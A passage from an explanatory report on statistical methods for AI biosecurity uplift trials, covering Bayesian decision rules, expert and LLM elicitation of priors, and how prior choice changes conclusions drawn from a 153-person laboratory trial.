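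Drug regulators have faced the same question. In January 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves new medicines, published draft guidance on using Bayesian analysis for the main result of a trial. FDA expects it to be especially valuable for rare diseases and for children, where few patients are available. Berry Consultants' *Guide to the Draft FDA Bayesian Guidance 2026* explains that the draft mainly discusses success criteria of the form

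P(d > a) > c

where d is the treatment effect, a is the smallest effect that counts and c is the required probability. Setting a to zero tests whether a drug works at all, and setting it to a non-inferiority margin tests whether the drug is acceptably close to an existing one. An uplift study would reverse the inequality and require a high probability that uplift is below the dangerous level.

The draft offers more than one way to set c. A company can choose c to give the trial a conventional Type I error rate (the chance of approving a drug that doesn't work). *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a commentary on a statistics blog, calls it "a bit disappointing" that this approach comes first, but praises the discussion of trials in which the company and the FDA agree not to calibrate to Type I error. For those trials, according to Cytel's *FDA's Bayesian Guidance*, the criterion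 can be based on the posterior probability itself or on weighing benefits against risks. Companies can then report other measures of performance, such as Bayesian power, which is the chance of success averaged over a prior.

Whichever approach a company takes, it has to show how the trial would perform. FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), a summary of the draft, explains that companies generally use simulation to do this. They generate many imaginary trials under different true effects and count how often the planned rule gives the right answer.

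The same check works for an uplift study. Suppose a developer clears a model when the posterior probability of at least a doubling is below 5%, and every study has the same precision as the 153-person trial. The table compares a flat prior with a sceptical prior that is centred on no uplift and has the same precision as the study. The normal distribution gives the error rates directly, without simulation.

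| Prior | Highest probability of a doubling that the rule allows | Chance of clearing a model that doubles success | Chance of clearing a model with no uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 5% | 5% | 28% |
| Sceptical | 5% | 10% | 42% |
| Sceptical, recalibrated | 2.8% | 5% | 28% |

The flat-prior rule would clear a harmless model only 28% of the time, so most harmless models would face unnecessary safeguards after a trial of this size. The sceptical prior clears more of them but doubles the chance of clearing a dangerous one. Tightening the rule to 2.8% brings that error back to 5% but removes the whole benefit of the prior, because the developer then makes the same decision as with the flat prior in every possible study.

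The central difficulty with insisting on both an informative prior and a conventional error rate is that the error rate describes only cases in which a doubling is real. A 10% error rate therefore overstates the practical danger if the prior rests on good evidence that doublings are rare, but it is a useful warning if that evidence is poor. A developer should report both the posterior and the error rate and explain why it trusts the prior, especially when the prior makes its own model look safer.

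### Choosing the analysis after seeing the data

Bayesian analysts make more choices than people who run a single test. They pick a prior for each unknown quantity, decide how to pool tasks and set a threshold. An analyst who wants a low probability of dangerous uplift could try several combinations and publish the most reassuring result. The pooled analysis of the 153-person trial was post hoc, although its published comparison of four models makes selective reporting easier to detect.

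Frequentist results depend on the analyst's choices too. OpenAI's result depended on whether it corrected for 50 tests or one. In the 153-person trial, the cell culture result became significant when the analysis left out people with poor attendance. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites a large project in which independent analysts reanalysed data from published social and behavioural research. About 74% of the reanalyses supported the original conclusion, but only 34% closely matched the original estimate. The 34% figure is more worrying for safety teams because a threshold decision depends on the size of the estimate.

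The main remedy for both approaches is for researchers to register the outcome, the statistical model, the prior and the threshold before they collect data. The FDA asks companies to specify and justify the prior in the trial protocol, explain how it influences the results and submit the details before the trial starts. An AI developer could submit the same details to an outside body that has no stake in the AI model's release.

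Registration stops an analyst from adjusting the prior to fit the results, but a developer can still register an optimistic prior. Registration can also commit researchers to a poor plan. Hong and colleagues registered a test that would have suited the completion rates they expected, but it had little power at the rates they found. A better plan for a hard task would specify what to do if hardly anyone succeeds, such as switching to a named hierarchical model.

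Publishing the counts in each arm is a second safeguard. Anyone who disagrees with the prior can then recalculate the posterior with a different one, because the simple methods for two success rates need only four numbers. For a hierarchical model, they also need each participant's results and the code.

### A stricter test can weaken a safety rule

The evaluation guidelines recommend the stricter 0.005 level for new claims because the field is young, researchers can analyse a trial in many ways, and early false positives could set bad precedents. They also advise researchers to treat p-values as a continuous scale and to describe evidence as suggestive, strong or very strong. They allow a looser standard for direct replications and for very large preregistered trials.

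A strict significance threshold makes sense for a researcher announcing that AI improves performance. If the claim is false, others may build on it for years, while a true effect that narrowly misses the threshold can await a larger trial. But a stricter threshold requires more participants. To detect a rise in success from 10% to 20% with 80% power, a study needs about 580 participants for a one-sided test at 0.005, compared with about 310 at 0.05.

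Mistakes have different consequences for a safety team. Suppose the team adds safeguards only when a test against zero uplift gives a p-value below 0.005. With a flat prior, this means waiting until the probability of some uplift exceeds 99.5%. Under the simple decision rule that compares how bad the two mistakes are, that threshold would be right only if unnecessary safeguards were 199 times as bad as missing a real danger. OpenAI made the opposite judgement about its own trial, noting that a false negative may be much worse than a false positive when evaluating model risk.

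The 0.005 level is cautious if the team instead uses it to test whether dangerous uplift can be ruled out, because the team then needs stronger evidence to clear a model. For the core tasks of the 153-person trial, the corresponding 99.5% upper bound on the risk ratio is 4.2, so a developer using that standard could not rule out a quadrupling of the success rate.

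## Can experts supply a prior for uplift?

A flat prior leaves out what people already know about novices, laboratories and LLMs. Experts can contribute that knowledge through elicitation, a structured interview that turns their judgement into a probability distribution. The procedure is well developed, but forecasters greatly overestimated participants' success in the 153-person trial, and virologists overestimated it the most. Those forecasts were about AI models from mid-2025, so it isn't clear how much to correct forecasts about newer models for the same error.

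### Asking the questions

The organiser of an elicitation starts by choosing people who know different parts of the problem. For a laboratory study these might be scientists who teach beginners, specialists in biosecurity and forecasters with good track records. Everyone gets the same briefing on the tasks, the criteria for success, the participants' background, the time allowed and the results of earlier studies. The organiser should keep a list of those studies, because adding a trial's data to the analysis after it has shaped the experts' answers would count it twice.

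Each expert first estimates what share of people in the internet arm will succeed without LLMs. The expert then assumes that this estimate is exactly right and estimates what share will succeed with LLMs. Asking only for the risk ratio would hide important disagreements, since one expert might predict a doubling from 5% to 10% and another a doubling from 40% to 80%.

A good facilitator also asks who the extra successes would be. Gelman, Krefman and colleagues (2026) recommend considering how an effect varies before settling on a realistic average. Suppose an expert expects 12% of novices to succeed without LLMs and 27% with them. Of every 100 novices, 88 would fail without LLMs, and at least 15 of those 88 would have to succeed with LLMs. Some of the 88 will drop out, and others will fail for reasons that advice can't fix, such as clumsy handling of cells. An expert who considers these groups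 may decide that 15 is too many.

Experts should give a range as well as a best guess. Someone who answers 27% might be almost certain that the rate is between 20% and 35%, or might not be surprised by 10% or 70%. Facilitators often ask for the lowest and highest plausible values before the median, because people who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it. The form of the question can also affect the answer. DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt (2020), in *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, randomly varied how they asked people to predict the results of three economics studies. The variations mostly made little difference, but people who used a slider with wider bounds gave higher forecasts.

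### Turning a range into a prior

Suppose that the expert's median for the risk ratio is 2.25 (27% ÷ 12%), with a 95% range of about 0.84 to 6. The range is lopsided, with much more room above the median than below it, but it becomes almost symmetrical on the log scale:

ln 0.84 = −0.17, ln 2.25 = 0.81, ln 6 = 1.79

A normal distribution therefore fits well. Its mean is the log of the median, 0.81, and its standard deviation is the width of the range on the log scale divided by 3.92:

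standard deviation = (1.79 + 0.17) ÷ 3.92 = 0.50

The facilitator then tells the expert that this prior implies a probability of about 5% that LLMs don't help, 59% that they at least double the success rate, and 5.5% that they multiply it by five or more. If 12% of people succeed without LLMs, the ends of the range correspond to success rates of about 10% and 72% with LLMs.

The expert may object to some of these figures. If they think there is a 15% chance that LLMs don't help, the standard deviation must rise to 0.78 if the median is to stay the same, and the 95% range widens to 0.49 to 10.4. An expert who finds a tenfold increase absurd needs a differently shaped distribution, with more probability below 1 but without a longer upper tail. The facilitator adjusts the curve until the expert accepts the figures it implies.

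The prior also has to be consistent with the baseline success rate. A virologist who expects 30% of people to succeed without LLMs cannot also expect a sixfold increase, because that would mean a success rate of 180%. For tasks with high success rates, the organiser can fit the prior to the odds ratio, which has no upper limit.

An elicited prior can outweigh a trial, so small changes in its standard deviation matter. With a standard deviation of 0.5, this prior has a precision of 4, while the 153-person trial, with nine completions, has a precision of 2.36.

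### Combining several experts

Suppose a second expert has the same standard deviation but a median of 1, meaning no uplift. An analyst could combine the two priors in several ways, and the choice greatly affects the probability of a high ratio.

| Method | Median ratio | 95% range | Probability of at least a tripling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the two probability distributions | 1.5 | 0.44 to 5.1 | 15% |
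| Average the experts' quantiles on the log scale | 1.5 | 0.56 to 4.0 | 8% |
| Multiply the distributions, as if each expert were a separate study | 1.5 | 0.75 to 3.0 | 2.5% |

For a safety decision, averaging the experts' distributions is a better default than multiplying them, because the average keeps their disagreement, including the more worried expert's upper tail. Multiplying makes two experts who disagree look more certain together than either was alone, which makes sense only if they reached their views from entirely separate evidence.

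The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) combines experts' judgements through discussion instead of a formula. The experts write down their judgements privately, then explain their differences. With a facilitator's help, they agree on a distribution that a rational, impartial observer might hold after hearing the discussion. This brings out reasons that a formula would miss, such as one expert's knowledge that beginners often contaminate their cells, but a confident or senior person can sway the group. The support for SHELF comes mainly from psychological research into how people make judgements, since few studies have checked its agreed distributions against later outcomes.

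Cooke's classical model weights experts' forecasts by how well they answer test questions to which the organiser knows the answers. The experts give a range for each answer, and the organiser scores them on calibration (whether the true values fall inside their ranges as often as they should) and on how narrow the ranges are. In past elicitations, these weights have usually produced better forecasts than equal weights on questions left out of the scoring, although the advantage is smaller than on the test questions.

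Work on economics and psychology studies also supports weighting by past accuracy. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) found that people who forecast one study well tended to forecast others well. Those who were more confident in their accuracy were less accurate, so weighting people by confidence would make the combined forecast worse. For uplift studies, good test questions are hard to find because so few trials exist.

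In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts make private estimates, see everyone's answers without names, discuss them and then make new private estimates, which the organiser averages. In tests that included a large geopolitical forecasting tournament, the second estimates were generally more accurate than the first. Good evidence also supports the averaging step. In *Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2018), academics predicted how 15 different incentives would affect people's effort at a task, and the average forecast was more accurate than 96% of the individual ones.

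IDEA is probably the easiest of these methods to use in the few weeks before a model's release, because the experts don't have to agree and nobody has to write a long set of test questions. An organiser with suitable test questions could still use them to weight the second estimates.

### What forecasters expected from the laboratory trial

The 153-person trial is the best available check on expert priors for uplift. Before the results were in, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict what share of each arm would complete all three core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The sample had 30 superforecasters (people with strong records of forecasting world events), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The table shows their median answers and the rates Hong and colleagues assumed when planning the trial.

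| Forecast | Internet arm | LLM arm | Implied ratio | Implied difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial planners | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 | 21.6 points |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 | 10 points |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 | 8 points |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.25 | 15 points |
| Observed result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | −1.4 points |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. The groups were small, so this ranking is uncertain, and none of the differences between groups was statistically significant. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the forecasters, the same order appeared more than 75% of the time.

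Virologists predicted the two success rates least accurately, but the ratio of their median predictions was the closest to the observed ratio. It also nearly matches the 1.32 that Hong and colleagues later estimated from all five tasks. This comparison is rough because a ratio of medians can differ from the median of each person's own ratio. Virologists may have overestimated novices generally but had a fairly sensible view of how much LLMs would add. An organiser who scored experts only on success rates would have given virologists little weight in a prior for the ratio.

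The trial also contradicts some of these forecasts much more strongly than others. If 12% of people could complete the tasks without LLMs, there would be about a 9% chance of five or fewer successes among 76, so the median forecast for the internet arm could have been right. If 27% could complete them with LLMs, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 would be less than one in a million. But the forecasters' implied ratio of 2.25 lies inside the trial's 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so their ratio could have been about right even if both success rates were much lower than they expected.

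Hong and colleagues suggest that the tasks were much harder for novices than expert advice and pilot tests had indicated. But 55% of the internet arm managed cell culture, which the planners had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor.

The trial was too small because its planners overestimated the effect. They planned for 75 people per arm to reach 90% power. Under the median forecasts of 12% and 27%, they would have needed about 115 per arm, and under the superforecasters' forecasts of 8% and 16%, about 280. A planner who considered the superforecasters' forecasts plausible would have known that 153 people in total might not be enough.

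Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters answered again, having seen the results and one another's predictions. They now expected 7% of the LLM arm to succeed in a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, and 11% in a repeat in 2030. Half of the 2026 answers lay between 6% and 7.5%. This narrow range reflects how closely the forecasters agreed, and would make a poor prior for the trial's result. Even if the true rate were 7%, the observed rate in a new arm of 77 people would fall outside that range most of the time by chance.

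### Track records in other fields

DellaVigna and Vivalt analysed 53,298 forecasts from 100 projects, 66 of which had results available, on the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers ask others to predict their findings. On average, forecasters overestimated the effects of treatments, but their average forecast was still a good guide to which effects would be larger. Academics did better than non-academics, but expertise in the particular field made no difference.

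To correct for this, DellaVigna and Vivalt propose "optimal forecasts" that shrink the predicted effects and give more weight to forecasters with good track records. In the worked example, halving the mean on the log scale would reduce the median ratio from 2.25 to 1.5. The right amount of shrinkage for uplift is unknown, because the platform's projects cover topics such as cash grants, voting and consumer behaviour.

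*Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) reports that experts' predictions were no better than simple rules, such as assuming that a psychological influence has no effect. One suggested cause is that people judge from the information in front of them and overlook what is missing. An expert asked about LLMs in a laboratory may similarly focus on the information the models can provide and think too little about broken routines, lost samples and boredom.

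Experts have made the opposite mistake about AI's own capabilities. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 specialists in biosecurity and biology and 22 leading generalist forecasters. They asked when an AI system would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problems in laboratory experiments. Most participants thought this would happen after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, OpenAI's o3 had already matched a top team by April 2025. AI had probably also reached a second capability in the survey, strong performance on long written questions about creating biological threats.

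This error matters because the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top virology team. Experts who thought AI was years from doing so were therefore judging present risk from outdated beliefs about AI. A briefing with current test results would have corrected those beliefs, but it might also have led them to expect too much of novices using the same models, such as the participants in the 153-person trial, who had o3.

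### Shared information and conflicts of interest

Adding experts helps much less when they have learned from the same sources. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ, then n experts are worth only

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten experts are worth 1.8 and 77 are worth just under two. Suppose an analyst treated 77 people as independent, each with a median of 2.25 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Multiplying their distributions would give a 95% range of 2.0 to 2.5, a nearly certain doubling that the trial's participants came nowhere near.

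Experts on AI and biology probably have a good deal in common. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited some of its specialists from major workshops on AI and biosecurity and from think tanks in the field. Some researchers also worked on more than one of the main studies. Luca Righetti, who built the epidemic model, worked on both the 153-person trial and the 2025 forecasting study. Seth Donoughe worked on both the forecasting study and the computer-based trial by Zhang and colleagues. Agreement between such studies is weaker evidence than agreement between studies by unconnected researchers, though overlap is normal in a small field and doesn't mean that anyone's judgement is wrong.

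Conflicts of interest can push a prior in either direction. A developer's employees benefit if uplift looks small, while a biosecurity organisation may find it easier to raise money if uplift looks large. Two funders of the 153-person trial, Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, each had a representative on its advisory board. Hong and colleagues report that funders advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it. These connections don't show that the funders changed any result.

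Excluding every expert with an interest in the result would remove many of the people who know most. It is more practical to publish each expert's affiliation and distribution, then recalculate the prior without each group in turn. If removing a developer's staff moves the median ratio from 1.2 to 2, readers should know that before they see a posterior. Test questions also offer some protection if they touch on the same interests, because experts who consistently slant their answers will score badly.

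### Language models in place of experts

A developer short of time could ask LLMs for the prior. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, cites AutoElicit, a method for getting priors for predictive models from LLMs, and a 2025 report by SaferAI on using LLMs to simulate expert judgement about AI risk.

The strongest evidence in favour comes from economics. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave LLMs without internet access the registered plans of studies and asked them to predict results that became public only after the models' training data ended. On 862 results from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations of the outcome, compared with 0.082 for a rule that predicted the average effect in the other papers. For a task that 12% of people complete, 0.053 standard deviations is about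 1.7 percentage points.

The ranges were good as well. Vivalt asked each model for an interval that should contain the result 80% of the time. Five of the six models' intervals contained it between 74.7% and 82.9% of the time. Only the oldest model, GPT-5.1, was clearly overconfident, with intervals that contained the result 65.3% of the time. Intervals also tended to be wider when errors were larger. An analyst needs ranges like these from a source of priors, because a prior with a good median but a far too narrow range can do more damage than a flat one.

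These studies differ greatly from an uplift trial. Most effects in Vivalt's sample were small, so a forecaster who cautiously predicted small effects would usually have made small errors. She included only studies with detailed plans and results that she could match to a question, and these may be the easiest to predict. She compared the LLMs with simple rules and earlier studies, so the test doesn't show that they would beat a panel of experts on the same questions. She screened for results that could have leaked into the training data, but could not rule out leakage.

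General forecasting tests don't settle how models compare with people either. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* (October 2025) that superforecasters were still modestly ahead of the best LLMs. The Forecasting Research Institute has since announced that several models are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, while the models keep improving. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the comparison because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but its objection is sound.

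LLM forecasts also have the problems of shared information and conflicts of interest. When Vivalt repeated identical requests, the two sets of forecasts had an average correlation of 97%, so asking one model ten times yields little more than one opinion. Models from different companies may have learned from many of the same documents. If a developer asks its own model how dangerous the model is, critics can point to the developer's conflict of interest, even if the answer is accurate. LLM forecasts are most useful when they are treated as one more set of forecasts on the panel and scored on the same test questions as the rest.

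### Should past overestimation lower the prior?

The case for discounting expert forecasts is that forecasters have repeatedly overestimated both treatment effects, across dozens of social science projects, and how many novices would succeed with LLMs. Many obstacles in the laboratory also have little to do with how much information a model can provide. A better model can't steady a novice's hands or make them attend for eight weeks, so experts who overlooked such obstacles in 2025 could easily overlook them again.

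The case against is that both the models and the quantity experts are judging have changed. The laboratory forecasts were about the models of mid-2025, and a single trial with nine completions provides little evidence of how far off the experts were on the ratio. Experts also underestimated progress in AI capability. On biology tasks done at a computer, Zhang and colleagues found that novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). LLMs working alone often did better than novices using them, which suggests that people could gain more from the same models as they learn to use them.

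A blanket discount would make large effects like that one very unlikely. The worked prior, with a median of 2.25, gives an 11% probability to a ratio above 4.16. Lowering the median to 1.5 with the same standard deviation cuts this to 2%. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy on questions, not completion of laboratory work, so their result doesn't directly test the prior. Still, a developer should hesitate to nearly rule out an effect of that size for a new model.

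The discount may also be redundant. After the forecasters saw the trial's results, their median forecast for a 2026 LLM arm was 7%. If 6.6% of people again succeeded with only the internet, the ratio of success rates would be about 1.06. These experts have already corrected for their past optimism, so an analyst who shrank their new forecasts for the same reason would be correcting twice.

For experts who haven't seen such feedback, the analyst can both lower the centre of the prior and widen it. With a median of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.75 on the log scale, the 95% range runs from 0.34 to 6.5. The probability of at least a fivefold increase is 5.4%, almost the same as the 5.5% under the experts' original prior. The analyst thus gives modest uplift a higher probability than the experts did, without treating their past optimism as evidence that a much more capable model is safe.

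## How far does the prior change the answer?

Hong and colleagues' 153-person trial had only nine completions of the core tasks, so the prior can easily outweigh the data. The probability that LLMs at least doubled novices' success is 0.8% with one reasonable-looking prior and 25% with another.

### One trial, three priors

The counts are again 4 successes among 77 people with LLMs and 5 among 76 without, which give a log risk ratio of −0.236 with a precision of 2.36. The three priors are all for the log risk ratio:

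- **Flat.** Every value is equally probable.
- **Sceptical.** The prior is centred on no uplift, with 95% of its probability between a halving and a doubling. Its standard deviation is 0.693 ÷ 1.96 = 0.354, so its precision is 8.0.
- **Forecast-based.** The mean is 0.81 (a ratio of 2.25, from the forecasters' median success rates) and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the precision is 4.

For the sceptical prior, the formula for combining a normal prior with an estimate gives

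mean = (0 × 8.0 − 0.236 × 2.36) ÷ (8.0 + 2.36) = −0.054

standard deviation = 1 ÷ √10.36 = 0.311

A doubling is then (0.693 + 0.054) ÷ 0.311 = 2.40 standard deviations above the mean, and 0.8% of a normal distribution is higher than that. For the forecast-based prior,

mean = (0.81 × 4 − 0.236 × 2.36) ÷ (4 + 2.36) = 0.422

standard deviation = 1 ÷ √6.36 = 0.397

so a doubling is only 0.68 standard deviations above the mean.

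| Prior | Probability of a doubling before the trial | Median ratio after it | Ratio above 1 | Ratio above 2 | Ratio above 3 | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | not defined | 0.79 | 36% | 8% | 2.0% | 2.3 |
| Sceptical | 2.5% | 0.95 | 43% | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.6 |
| Forecast-based | 59% | 1.5 | 86% | 25% | 4.4% | 2.9 |

The sceptic ends up thirty times less worried about a doubling than the forecaster, but they were already 24 times apart before the trial. The results cut the sceptic's odds of a doubling by a factor of about three and the forecaster's by more than four, but nine completions are too few to bring their views together.

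All three upper bounds are below 3, so a tripling is improbable whichever prior is right. It is unclear whether LLMs helped at all, since the probability that they did ranges from 36% to 86% depending on the prior.

For a doubling, none of the three priors justifies safeguards if missing a danger would be less than three times as bad as adding unnecessary safeguards. All three justify them if it would be more than about 120 times as bad, so the choice of prior changes the decision only between those two figures. Many people would put the ratio well above 120 for a model that might help someone cause an epidemic, and they can agree on safeguards without agreeing on a prior.

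### Why a flat prior can mislead

A flat prior makes enormous effects as probable as small ones, so it is less neutral than it looks. Analysts often approximate it with a very wide normal distribution. Goligher, Tomlinson and colleagues (2018), in *Extracorporeal Membrane Oxygenation for Severe Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome*, used one with a standard deviation of 10 on the log risk ratio. According to their table, this prior gives a 49% probability that the treatment cuts deaths by at least 30%. About half of its probability is on risk ratios above 1,000 or below 0.001, which no doctor would consider plausible.

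With plenty of data, using a flat prior hardly matters, because the results rule out the absurd values it allows. With few data, a noisy estimate can be far too high, and a flat prior does nothing to correct it. A statistics blog post, *Bayesian inference completely solves the multiple comparisons problem* (2016), argues that flat priors consistently give bad inferences when studies are noisy and real effects are small. Bayesian probabilities are right on average if the true effects follow the prior, but a flat prior implies that most true effects are thousandfold, which nobody believes.

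Whether a prior is flat also depends on the scale, and the choice of scale matters more in the ten-person Los Alamos study. For success on the first attempt, uniform priors on the two success rates gave a 53% probability of at least a doubling and 15% of at least a fivefold increase. A flat prior on the log ratio gives 66% and 30%, although the normal approximation is crude with four successes and doesn't account for the impossibility of a fivefold rise from a rate above 20%. With the sceptical prior, the probability of a doubling is 4%.

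The log-odds scale, which hierarchical models generally use for successes and failures, has the same problem. A normal prior that looks vague, with a standard deviation of 10 on the log odds of success, gives a 65% probability that the success rate is below 1% or above 99%, as if most tasks were either nearly impossible or trivially easy.

*Bayesian Versus Frequentist Estimation for Structural Equation Models in Small Sample Contexts* reviews many simulation studies of structural equation models, which relate measured variables to underlying ones such as skill. With small samples and diffuse default priors, Bayesian estimates were often more biased than frequentist ones, and only priors based on real information reduced the bias. These models are more complicated than a comparison of two success rates, so the size of the bias doesn't carry over to uplift studies. But default priors are also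 a risk for anyone who fits a hierarchical model to a small trial.

### Priors from thousands of medical trials

An alternative to a flat prior is one based on the sizes of past effects. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) builds such a prior from 23,747 randomized trials in the Cochrane database, a large collection of reviews of medical evidence. The analysis divides each trial's estimated effect by its standard error. The result is the true effect in units of the standard error (the signal-to-noise ratio) plus random noise of a known size. The analysis then removes the noise mathematically to estimate the distribution of true signal-to-noise ratios, which can serve as a prior for a new trial.

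*A proposal for informative default priors scaled by the standard error* (2020) derives its prior only from phase 3 trials that compared a drug with a placebo. The prior is a mixture of two normal distributions centred on zero, with standard deviations of 2.1 and 3.6 standard errors. It divides small estimates by about 1.2.

A prior based on Phase 3 trials would barely change the uplift result. The log ratio would move from −0.236 to about −0.20, and the probability of a doubling from 8% to 7%. Phase 3 trials are a poor guide here because they test drugs that have already shown promise and enroll enough people to detect the expected benefit, so the true effects are often several standard errors from zero. For the 153-person trial, even the narrower part of the mixture allows ratios up to about 15.

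Scaling by the standard error also makes the prior depend on the sample size. If researchers tested the same AI model with a quarter as many people, the prior for its uplift would become twice as wide, although the model would be no more or less helpful. This is a reasonable shortcut in medicine, where researchers plan large trials when they expect small effects, but uplift researchers mostly choose their sample size based on money, staff and time.

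### How much do tasks differ?

The hierarchical model's prediction for a new task depends on another prior, which describes how much the effect of LLMs varies between tasks. With only five tasks in the trial, the data do little to correct a poor choice of this prior.

The table gives the probability that LLMs would at least double the success rate on a new task that 10% of novices complete unaided, under three priors for the standard deviation of the task effects on the log-odds scale. Two of the priors are half-normal distributions, which are the upper half of a bell curve centred on zero. The third treats every value from 0 to 5 as equally probable. The calculation uses the tasks' odds ratios, treats them as independent and assumes a flat prior for the average effect.

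| Prior for the variation between tasks | 95% of the prior is below | Using all five tasks | Using only the three core tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-normal, scale 0.2 | 0.39 | 4% | 6% |
| Half-normal, scale 0.5 | 0.98 | 8% | 13% |
| Uniform from 0 to 5 | 4.75 | 12% | 24% |

With three tasks, the choice of prior changes the answer by 18 percentage points, compared with 8 points for five tasks. The uniform prior also gives a 6% chance that LLMs would multiply the odds of success on the next task more than tenfold, compared with 0.3% for the half-normal prior with scale 0.5. The three core tasks had odds ratios between 0.8 and 1.8, so the results don't suggest such a large effect. It remains possible only because the uniform prior allows huge variation and three results are too few to rule it out.

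Smid (2018) found that the bias from default priors is especially bad for variance parameters such as this one. According to Williams (2018), Bayesian meta-analyses often overestimate the variation between studies, which makes their summary estimates too cautious. In a safety analysis, the same error would raise the upper bound on uplift, so a developer might add unnecessary safeguards, but this is less dangerous than the mistake caused by a prior that is too narrow.

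A half-normal prior with a scale of about 0.5 is a sensible starting point for uplift studies. It allows LLMs to be much more useful for some tasks than others, but makes it improbable that they leave the odds unchanged on one task and multiply them by 20 on the next. A team should still report the result with a narrower and a wider prior. Hong and colleagues compared different model structures but didn't report results under different priors.

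### Checking a prior against the data

The simplest check is to repeat the analysis with priors that represent opposing views. *Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials* describes how medical researchers use a sceptical prior, which assumes that a treatment probably makes little difference, and an enthusiastic one, which assumes that it works. A trial should stop early for success only if the results would convince a sceptic that the treatment works, and for failure only if they would convince an enthusiast that it doesn't. If the trial is large enough, the sceptic and the enthusiast should end up agreeing.

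In an uplift study, the "enthusiast" is the person who expects substantial uplift and is therefore worried about the AI model. Results should convince this person before they are used to clear a model, and should convince someone who expected no uplift before they are used to call it dangerous. By that standard, the 153-person trial rules out a tripling at the 5% level, because the probability of a tripling is 4.4% even under the forecast-based prior, but it does not rule out a doubling.

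Power-scaling is a finer check that an analyst can automate. *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling* (2021) proposes raising the prior to a power slightly above or below 1, then doing the same to the likelihood, and observing how the posterior changes. For a normal prior, a power of 1.25 multiplies the precision by 1.25, which represents somewhat firmer beliefs. Raising the likelihood to the same power is roughly like having 190 participants instead of 153.

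| Change | Power of 0.8 | Unchanged | Power of 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a doubling, scaling the forecast-based prior | 22% | 25% | 28% |
| Probability of a doubling, scaling the likelihood | 30% | 25% | 19% |

Strengthening the prior raises the probability, and strengthening the data lowers it. Scaling the sceptical prior moves the probability only between 1.3% and 0.5%, but that nearly threefold difference matters if a missed danger would be a hundred times as bad as a false alarm.

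A check that finds no sensitivity doesn't prove that the prior is harmless. *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling* warns that the method detects sensitivity only to power-scaling, not to other changes. A completely flat prior always passes the prior-scaling check, because a constant raised to any power is still a constant.

Another check compares the estimate with what the prior predicted. Held, Matthews and colleagues (2021), in *Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis*, describe a version by the statistician George Box:

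t = (estimate − prior mean) ÷ √(SE² + prior variance)

For the forecast-based prior, t = (−0.236 − 0.81) ÷ √(0.424 + 0.25) = −1.27. If that prior were right, a result at least this far from the prior mean would occur about 20% of the time. The corresponding probability for the sceptical prior is 75%. The trial fits the sceptical prior better but doesn't contradict either. It would have conflicted with the forecast-based prior at the 5% level if the observed ratio had been below 0.45 or above 11.

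This check covers only the ratio, which passes easily even though the forecast for the LLM arm was badly wrong. An analyst should therefore also check the predicted success rate in each arm. If both predictions fail, the experts evidently misjudged the task, and the ratio is less trustworthy even if it passes.

### Working backwards from the decision

An analyst can start with a conclusion and calculate the prior that would produce it. The British statistician I. J. Good proposed this reversal of Bayes's theorem in 1950. Held and colleagues applied it to the RECOVERY trial, which found that corticosteroids reduced deaths among patients in hospital with COVID-19. They calculated that, to remain unconvinced, someone would need a prior centred on no effect, with at least 95% of its probability on odds ratios between 0.84 and 1.19. A doctor who considers larger effects plausible should accept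 the result.

For an uplift trial, the useful question is which priors would allow a developer to go without extra safeguards. Suppose that the developer adds them when the probability of a doubling is above 5%. If the prior is normal and centred on no uplift, its only unknown is its precision. Let T be the sum of the prior's precision and the trial's, 2.36. The posterior mean is −0.557/T and the standard deviation is 1/√T, so the probability of a doubling is exactly 5% when

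(0.693 + 0.557/T) × √T = 1.645

The relevant solution is T = 3.86. The prior's precision is therefore 3.86 − 2.36 = 1.50, which gives a standard deviation of 0.82 and a 95% range from 0.20 to 5.0. Someone whose prior is centred on no uplift would add safeguards if it were wider than this and go without them if it were narrower.

| Add safeguards if the probability of a doubling is above | A missed danger is worse than a false alarm by a factor of | Priors centred on no uplift that lead to no safeguards |
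|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | All of them |
| 5% | 19 | 95% range narrower than 0.20 to 5.0 |
| 1% | 99 | 95% range narrower than 0.48 to 2.1 |

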